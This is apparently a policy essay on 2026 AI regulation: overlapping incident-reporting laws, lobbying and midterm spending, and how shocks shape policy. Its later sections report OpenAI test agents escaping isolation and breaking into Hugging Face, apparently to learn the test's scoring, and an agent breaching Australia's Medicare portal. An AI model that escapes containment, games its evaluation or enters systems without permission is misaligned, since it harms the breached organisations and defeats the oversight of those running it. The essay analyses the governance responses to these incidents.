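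The FRONTIER Act could reduce the American filings to one, if courts read its ceiling on "new" state obligations as Trahan's office did in July. But the ceiling would apply from enactment, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting channel. That could leave up to six months in which neither the states nor Commerce receives reports.

Duplicate filings are useful because the definitions miss different incidents. If the model escaped without deceiving anyone, the states would have no right to a report, but the AI Office might receive one on day 5. If the model was used only internally and altered its log, California would get a report and the AI Office might not. The authorities also have different follow-up powers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report,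 whereas the AI Office can demand documents and, under a confidentiality agreement, share what it learns with American regulators.

### One report for several authorities

Under mutual recognition, one authority would treat a report to another as meeting its own requirement. The state laws allow this in one direction only, since each can recognise an equivalent federal standard but not another state's. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would probably satisfy California's test, because they cover more incidents and set a shorter deadline. This would matter mainly under Trahan's later version, which sets a federal floor, because a federal law that displaced the state duty would leave no state requirement to meet.

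Recognizing a federal standard can also remove the benefit of overlapping rules, which is that a second government reads the reports. California's clause does not require a federal standard to provide for reports to California, so the state might have to rely on Commerce to pass them on. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send it their federal reports too. That adds almost no work, so New York's approach is the better model for other states.

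A shared form would be easier to introduce than full recognition. The state agencies have to set up reporting mechanisms anyway, and the statutes prescribe the same four items, so the agencies could agree on one form without new legislation. An annex could hold the extra detail the Code requests, and the developer could mark which parts each recipient must keep confidential. The EU has shown some interest in common formats. The European Commission sought alignment with an OECD reporting framework in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, which concerns high-risk systems, not models. According to the Institute, OpenAI has also called for common global standards.

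The form could work even if governments kept different definitions, but closer definitions would help. California's Executive Order N-9-26 asks state officials to recommend a new definition that covers loss of control. The Institute proposes making a model's circumvention of controls, or an autonomous cyberattack, reportable whether or not harm results, and letting California share reports with other states that protect them equally well. With those changes, the San Francisco developer could send one form to every American recipient on day 3 without first deciding whether its model had deceived it, then add the European annex by day 5.

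## How companies and campaigners choose where to press their case

Companies and campaigners try to have AI policy made by the body most likely to decide in their favor. Political scientists call this venue shopping and associate the idea with Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they examine why American policy on a subject can stay the same for decades and then change quickly. A small group of officials, legislators and companies often controls policy on a subject, and opponents rarely win in the venues that group controls. They do better by taking the subject to a court, another congressional committee or a state agency. Opponents of American nuclear power used all three in the 1970s.

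Companies and campaigners usually describe the subject differently when they change venue. AI companies that want Congress to act talk about interstate commerce and competition with China. Campaigners who want a state to act often talk about children, as Doug Fiefia did in Utah with his child protection plan.

Companies and campaigners choose a venue based on their chance of winning, the effort required, and whether a win there binds other venues. A win in Congress can bind every state but is hard to get. A state law is easier to pass and has no legal force elsewhere, but a strict one can affect the whole country because developers sell the same model everywhere. Campaigners therefore gain a lot from winning in one large state, and companies have to win in all of them to prevent this. If companies had a 90 percent chance of defeating each of ten unrelated state bills, they would have only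 about a 35 percent chance of defeating all ten. Even companies that lobby very well in the states therefore have reason to ask Congress to preempt state laws.

### Industry lobbies at both levels

The trade group CCIA opposes state bills one at a time while asking Congress for a single standard. On 4 March 2026 it spoke against Connecticut's SB 5, a broad bill on AI in employment, consumer services and platforms for young people. The legislature passed the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA's state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, then asked Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May to veto it, warning that "SB 5 risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont, a Democrat, signed it.

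Fragmentation among state laws is a weak reason for one governor to veto a bill, since a governor cannot stop other states from legislating. The argument is much stronger in Congress, which can preempt state laws. Opposing state bills also gives opponents more time to seek preemption, because each new state law gives more people something to defend. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," said Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

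Developers disagree about how much states should do. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied hard against state safety rules, according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* (Bloomberg). *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI still wanted only federal regulation, while Anthropic supported the laws in California and New York. On 9 September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national safety rules.

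Developers have also backed state laws that cost them little, such as SB 813 and AB 1405, California's two laws on AI auditors.

Many investors want no new rules from either level. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October, founders and funders said the White House's hands-off approach would raise profits for companies building AI for defence and security (Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026)). A venture firm holds shares in many small companies, so it may worry more about broad rules on AI products than about a law that covers only a few frontier developers.

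Meta put its money into state elections, giving $45 million to a committee that can work in several states and $20 million to one for California, according to *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026). State races are relatively cheap, so that money could affect many more of them than congressional races. Nvidia has concentrated on the White House, which controls export licences for its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the administration agreed to H200 sales to China, and the company has also sought out Democratic lobbyists, according to Lau and colleagues.

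### Campaigners start with the states

Campaigners for AI safety turned to state legislatures largely because Congress had passed nothing. A state bill can become law within months, and the same party often controls both the legislature and the governorship. By 2026 the campaigners also had state laws to protect, and state legislators had become some of their most useful allies in Washington.

In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze in the Great American AI Act. State legislators have no vote in Congress, but they can tell its members that a federal bill would cancel laws their own voters had supported. Fiefia signed the letter. He and Monique Priestley, a Democrat from Vermont, lead an AI task force at Future Caucus, a network of younger legislators, according to Broadband Breakfast. Five weeks after the letter, the FRONTIER Act appeared with a narrower ceiling.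 The lawmakers may have contributed to that change, but others had also criticized the draft.

State law is less useful to people who want to slow AI development itself. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

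The other two steps need a venue with wider reach. California can regulate companies that do business there, but it cannot negotiate a slowdown with China. Rival companies that agree to slow down may also break federal antitrust law, which only Congress can change. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, an appeal from campaigners and AI company staff, faces the same difficulty.

President Trump responded to the calls for restraint by saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Some critics thought the companies' appeals were meant to please investors before their stock market listings and voters before the midterms. That is possible, but Amodei's promise about evaluators at least gave outsiders something to check.

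Employees can pressure their own company more quickly than they can pressure a legislature. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-industry political group after many employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But staff depend on the company they are criticising. In October, three researchers whom OpenAI had fired said that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work there. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

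### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

Both sides spent money on elections to influence who would make future decisions. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections but cannot give money directly to candidates.

The largest pro-industry network is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national framework that overrides state laws. Its main donors include Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Public First, led by former members of Congress from both parties, wants stronger safeguards. It supports Democrats through a committee called Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through one called Defending Our Values.

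| | Leading the Future | Public First and similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on primaries, to 20 October | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Spending on general elections, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Network's total for the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by Public First's own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 backed by Public First |

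The October figures come from CNBC's count of federal filings, which UA.News reports in *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. They cover only reported spending on federal candidates, which probably explains much of the difference from NDTV Profit's totals. Neither network was the biggest spender in the election. The cryptocurrency industry's main committee spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

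The size of a network's fund is harder to establish than its spending. Leading the Future says it raised more than $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million in receipts that year. The larger figure covers the whole network and may include pledges. Filings also don't always show who was paid. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big sent over 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*).

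Public First also has a transparency problem. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had barred the use of its first $20 million to influence federal elections, though many people had assumed it was paying for election advertising. At least $5.5 million that the nonprofit passed to its super PACs early in the campaign therefore came from other donors, whom it did not name (Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*).

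Anthropic's gifts could still help the election effort indirectly. Tax rules prevent such a nonprofit from making election work its main activity, so spending more on public education allows it to spend more on politics. The group also sets a poor example by hiding its own donors, since its main demand of AI companies is transparency.

### What the money bought

The biggest contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, a safely Democratic seat. Think Big spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35.

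Leading the Future may have hoped that Bores's defeat would deter other state legislators from writing AI laws. But the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and the RAISE Act stayed in force. In November, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had also written state AI laws, won seats in Congress with help from Public First. Fiefia also won his seat in the Utah senate.

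The two networks then largely withdrew from competitive races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed filings and found that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future favoured safe seats, so its 41 wins are weak evidence that its money changed results. In its largest investment in a competitive general election, two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

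Backing a winning candidate does not guarantee their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. The AI groups' advertisements usually avoided mentioning AI, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*. A candidate who wins because of such advertisements has made no promise to voters about AI, though donors may still get a meeting with the candidate.

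Donors seem to have noticed these limits. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta's committees had refunded $25 million of the company's $65 million by October. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to finance another large primary campaign in 2028.

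### What the midterms showed about AI

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and flipped six governorships, giving them their first majority of governors since 2011. They took full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. State attorneys general can enforce consumer laws against AI companies without waiting for a new statute.

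Voters sided against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a tally in the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a "major" factor, though news reports differ on whether the question mentioned AI or only data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters worried more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

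It is harder to tell whether AI changed who won. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed local data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics (The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*). But these voters might have favoured Democrats for a reason the survey did not measure. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre near them but still predominantly voted Republican. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas turned against new data centre permits before the election but still lost.

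The results also suggest that the national swing mattered more than candidates' positions on AI. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, whether they favoured light regulation or stronger safeguards. CBS concluded from its wider exit poll that the election was mainly a referendum on Trump and that economic frustration had hurt his party.

Polls about data centres are weak evidence of public opinion on frontier safety laws, because someone can oppose a local building over water or electricity prices and have no view on independent audits. A more relevant CNBC survey, conducted before the election, found that 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, while 32 percent wanted them to continue. Democrats can reasonably cite this as support for federal legislation, but the survey did not cover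 whether that legislation should override state laws.

In Congress, venue shopping now includes a contest between committees. Some Democrats want a select or joint committee on AI, which could bring work on the subject into one place. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel because it would take work away from them. Their control of the schedule would let them delay or rewrite AI bills. A new bipartisan caucus on AI safety can help write legislation but has no formal power to advance it.

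### Do companies want federal rules to weaken state ones?

Critics suspect that companies ask for federal rules mainly to get rid of state ones. The 2025 moratorium supports this suspicion because it included no federal duties to replace the state rules. So do the stated aims of Leading the Future. Citation Needed, a website that tracks AI money in politics, says the network's main goal is a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules.

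The suspicion that companies ask for federal law because they expect it to be weak does not fit every company. Anthropic has supported state laws while asking for federal ones. OpenAI called for mandatory rules after two House proposals that would have required frontier developers to pay for regular audits, so it could not assume that a federal law would be weak. OpenAI could still gain from a federal law, because a single set of predictable duties may suit a large developer better than laws that any state can tighten.

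A company's position on Lori Trahan's floor version of the FRONTIER Act is a better test of what it wants than any statement of principle. Companies that mainly want strong national rules have reason to support the bill, while those that mainly want relief from state rules have reason to oppose it. Some companies sincerely worried about conflicting rules might also oppose it, but they could ask for a narrower ceiling limited to actual conflicts. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in July praising the original bill, even though that version included the ceiling CCIA wants, which suggests it also had doubts about the federal duties.

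### Do safety campaigners use states to push Congress?

Supporters of preemption sometimes accuse safety campaigners of creating a patchwork of state laws to force Congress to act. There is some evidence that state laws have this effect. In 2025, supporters offered no federal safety duties in exchange for preemption, but by mid-2026, after California and New York had passed their own laws, the main House proposals included safety frameworks and audits. State laws gave companies more to gain from preemption, so members of Congress could ask for more in exchange.

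The campaigners' intentions vary more. Fiefia's talk of state laboratories and SB 53's clause on federal standards suggest that some supporters of state laws expected a national one to follow. But the 203 lawmakers also wanted states to keep their authority after Congress acted. If they had only wanted to provoke a federal bill, they could have accepted the June draft, which offered federal audits in return for a temporary freeze.

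States have not yet forced Congress to pass anything. Companies can block a federal bill more easily than campaigners can pass one. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded his opponents that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The same rule lets the Democrats' 56 senators easily stop a bill that would override state laws.

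## How external shocks change AI policy

Opponents of an AI law can often block it for years, especially in Congress. An external shock, meaning a sudden event outside the ordinary policy process, can weaken their position within days. The largest so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. By early December, the attack had led to investigations, lawsuits and company promises in several countries. But no legislature appears to have enacted a frontier AI law that it was not already considering before the attack.

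### Three accounts of sudden change

John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), divides policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to believe that a condition needs action. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals, often years before anyone powerful wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and changes of government. Change becomes likely when the streams meet in a "policy window", which usually closes quickly. In Kingdon's account, a shock matters if somebody has a proposal ready and a sufficiently powerful politician wants to use it.

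Thomas Birkland puts more weight on organised groups. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public learns of the event at about the same time as policymakers. Groups that had been losing the argument can then claim that existing policy has failed. Birkland found that earthquakes produced steadier pressure for prevention than hurricanes, largely because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes.

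Baumgartner and Jones describe policy as a "punctuated equilibrium", in which long periods of stability end in bursts of change. Attention grows because one committee's hearing encourages others to claim the subject too. Their theory predicts that many venues will act at about the same time and that the change may be out of proportion to the event, but it doesn't predict which event will start the burst.

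Studies of other fields suggest that most disasters do not lead to new laws. Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues compared 85 countries over eight years and found that those with more frequent or more severe disasters were generally no more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk (*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, 2021).

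A shock can also help the side whose position it seemed to weaken. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in a US state by about 15 percent over the next year. Mass shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun rules, but where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened them rose by about 75 percent.

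Some disasters end a legislative deadlock. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made many of the changes itself, tightening its rules under powers it already had.

### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mythos Preview

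OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, EU governments agreed on a version of the AI Act that already contained provisions on general-purpose AI, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted them. But its popularity led the European Parliament to propose stricter duties for the underlying models in 2023. China's regulators issued binding measures on generative AI within eight months of the launch. In the United States, President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from companies and then signed an executive order, which his successor revoked.

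The Chinese developer DeepSeek caused a different kind of shock in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at an apparently much lower cost. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy's data protection regulator blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices.

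In Washington, DeepSeek's R1 mostly strengthened policies that were already under way. The Biden administration had issued its worldwide chip export rule a week before the model's release, and Trump had revoked Biden's AI order before the stock market fell. Supporters of deregulation and supporters of chip controls could both cite R1, and both were more concerned with China's progress than with the model's safety.

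Claude Mythos Preview affected US AI safety policy. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" standard. The next month, Anthropic reported that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and gave it only to selected partners. By late May, some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026).

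The administration then signed three more testing agreements and issued its June order on early access to models. The agreements and the order both relied on voluntary cooperation, and neither was entirely new. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for government evaluations of frontier models. Mythos Preview probably made officials act sooner, and it may explain why the order's benchmarks measure only hacking ability.

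### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. The company had detected the intrusion and begun containing it before it knew who was responsible. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, they found that about 700 of more than 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

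More disclosures kept the subject in the news. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had reached outside systems. By late August Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had also announced failures to contain agents, according to LawAI. In September OpenAI said its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites but had obtained only public information. By 6 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

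The table lists the main responses and what was already under way when OpenAI made its first disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Venue and response | Kind | Already under way on 21 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Congress: members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Talk | Yes, sponsors had released a draft in June |
| 3 August | Senate: five Democrats write to the administration | Talk | Partly; much of the letter concerned June's action against Anthropic |
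| 18 August | OpenAI: announces a two-week pause in part of its training | Voluntary promise | No |
| Late August and 6 November | European Commission: sends information requests to developers | Existing power | The powers had a fixed start date of 2 August |
| 9 September | California: governor signs SB 813 and AB 1405 on AI auditors | New law | Yes, both bills dated from 2025 |
| 9 September | Senate: Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | Existing power | No |
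| 23 September | UN Security Council: hears from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | Talk | Unclear |
| Late September | OpenAI: pauses training of its most capable models and delays a release | Voluntary promise | No |
| 29 September | White House: six companies sign the Accord | Voluntary promise | No |
| 30 September | FTC: confirms an inquiry, then sends subpoenas in mid-October | Existing power | Possibly |
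| 6 October | Australian parliament: questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Existing power | No, parliament set up the committee in August |
| 14 October | Eight US states: sue OpenAI | Existing power | Unclear; the suits mainly concern chatbots |
| 10 November | Australian government: accepts 18 recommendations | Talk | Partly; it had announced AI legislation on 15 July |
| 16 November | California's attorney general: sues OpenAI over the attack | Existing power | No |

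### Responses in the United States

Members of Congress mostly used the attack to support proposals they already had. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan filed the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the bill grew out of the discussion draft they had released on 4 June. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," Trahan wrote when she urged Congress to pass it (quoted in FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). Obernolte said the attack showed why CAISI needed more resources. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited it when they introduced a bill to require "kill switches", which California's vetoed SB 1047 had also included two years earlier.

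The Senate letter of 3 August raised concerns about both safety and China. Spencer Fane calls the letter bipartisan, but all five senators it names are Democrats. They wrote that the federal government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". They also complained that the administration's unpredictable restrictions on models gave customers a reason to choose Chinese ones. They asked which legal powers officials intended to use and how a company could appeal.

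Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions and accused it of letting the tests continue after it knew that agents were misbehaving. The outside researchers did not try to determine when OpenAI first knew, so they did not establish this. Hawley also noted that the researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI handled them.

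In September, the most promising bipartisan talks in the Senate were between Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, who were working on an AI safety bill. They were doing so largely because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned with a warning about human extinction, according to sources cited by LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The talks had not produced a law by early December. Congress had also done little with the Senate's 2024 bipartisan report on AI, as Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out.

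The FTC could investigate under its existing consumer protection powers, and it confirmed its inquiry one day after the White House Accord. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer, so it may have started before the attack. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

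A deception case would be fairly straightforward if a company had advertised safeguards it did not use. To show that careless testing was unfair, the FTC would have to prove that it caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, which is harder when the main victim was another technology company.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also relied on older law. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up related profits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could restrict OpenAI more than the fines available under SB 53, but Bonta would have to win a difficult case first. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

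The eight states that sued in October were mostly Republican-led, including Iowa, Kansas and Montana. They mainly accused OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety for children and other vulnerable users. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that they also cited the cyber incidents, which gave them further evidence for their complaint.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

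In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It obtained some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct who learned of the incident and when.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
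|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
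| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

At the October hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company's response "was not good enough". He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would accept mandatory disclosure. Kwon wanted elected representatives to take over some of the choices that AI companies now make alone, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

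On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. It also promised a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. One recommendation is to consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

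The recommendation asks the Australian government only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting when models go rogue. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* overstates this by saying that Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report such incidents immediately. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

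Australia was already moving towards AI regulation when the Medicare breach became public. In December 2025 the government had dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Albanese reversed course on 15 July 2026, when he announced that he would legislate national AI standards. His announcement came six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and more than two months before the public learned of the Medicare breach.

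But the July plan mainly concerned energy, water, copyright and national sovereignty. The Australian Labor Party's release, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), mentions safety only in passing. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, says the safety priorities ministers announced the following week were largely about consumers, workplaces and privacy. The breach therefore probably had more effect on what the law will cover than on whether there will be a law.

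IBTimes Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* reports that a consultation that closed on 9 October already proposed requiring companies that train advanced models in Australia to report incidents. This requirement would not cover a foreign company that trains its models elsewhere. A useful law would have to, because a model trained abroad can still break into an Australian website.

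### Testing the accounts

How quickly each venue responded depended heavily on the powers it already had. Legislators made statements within days, but the European Commission could require answers in late August because its enforcement powers had just taken effect. American regulators and attorneys general also used existing law. Companies could pause and restart training without anyone's permission. Of the 14 responses in the table, six used existing powers and only one was new law.

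Kingdon's account explains the difference between Australia and the United States fairly well. Albanese had already committed to legislation, so officials could add safety duties to a bill they were preparing. Congress had proposals too, but Trump called warnings about AI a "HOAX", and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. When leaders of both parties wanted chip controls after the Nvidia scandal, they advanced existing bills within weeks. A weakness of the theory is that observers can usually tell a policy window was open only after something has passed.

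Birkland's theory fits the first weeks after the attack. By the end of July, dozens of groups, including Public Citizen, had called for a congressional investigation, and Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that voluntary safety practices had failed. But the attack left no large group of victims who could tell legislators how it had harmed them, which may be one reason it led to more inquiries than laws.

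The Medicare breach fits Birkland's definition less well because policymakers and the public did not learn of it at the same time. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government. If companies control when an incident becomes known, they also influence whether it becomes a political shock. A reporting duty would reduce that influence, so it could affect later AI laws as well as the handling of incidents.

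It is too early to properly test Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium. As they would expect, many venues took up the subject at once, and OpenAI, which had lobbied against state safety rules, now asks for mandatory national ones. But most frontier AI law is the same as it was before the attack. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and less than five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Control of Congress will also change in January.

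Shocks have pushed governments towards both safety and rivalry. Officials treated DeepSeek's success mainly as a competition problem because it showed a foreign company catching up. The Hugging Face attack was easier to present as a safety problem because an American company had lost control of its own agents. It also gave Washington and Beijing a reason to set up a channel for AI incidents. Australia's response mixed safety with concern about dependence on foreign companies. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future* warns that the United States could cut off a model that Australian systems rely on.

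### Preparing before the next shock

Supporters of advance preparation argue that a government cannot build the capacity to deal with an AI crisis once it has begun. At a Washington event on 24 August, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and clear government response plans "before the next major incident". A new House caucus on AI safety intends to assess the causes of such incidents and advise Congress, according to Lau and colleagues, but it cannot make a company answer its questions.

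Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, also of LawAI, develop the argument in *Radical Optionality*. They think AI could transform society within ten years, and that nobody yet knows which dangers will matter most or how to prevent them. They therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly acquire the staff, information and legal authority they would need to intervene. Their case depends on whether such powers stay cheap and limited until a government needs them. An administration could also misuse a broad emergency power, as many critics thought the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

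Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned about overcorrection two months before the attack. In the Washington Examiner, he argued that officials who respond to every advance with "panic and heavier regulation" have no real policy. He thinks light regulation allowed the growth of useful internet businesses that no official had foreseen, and that CAISI's voluntary tests already give the government an early warning.

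His general warning is sound, but the July attack weakened his case for relying on voluntary tests. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them, and an unreleased internal model did most of the damage. A government test of a model before its public release would not necessarily reveal how safely the company runs its own experiments.

The history of drug regulation supports both sides. Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill to reform the American drug industry in 1961, after long hearings about prices. In July 1962 the public learned that an official at the Food and Drug Administration had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, off the American market. Congress passed a revised version of Kefauver's bill that October. The new law required companies to prove that drugs worked, although the scandal had been about safety. The economist Sam Peltzman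 estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though others attribute part of the fall to other causes.

A ready proposal may therefore pass without addressing the problem the shock revealed. The FRONTIER Act's annual audits would catch poorly isolated tests only if the developer's own safety framework covered them. Its 72-hour reporting rule is better suited to the Medicare case. If the breach counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, which would have had to warn Australia.

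Legislators can also pass a rule early and delay its start. LawAI describes an "automatability trigger", under which a safety duty begins only once AI has made compliance cheap. In its example, a rule on exporting dangerous models would start a month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated system could identify them for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of 1 percent or less. This would reduce the risk of regulating too early, but a Secretary who opposed the rule could postpone it by never making the finding.
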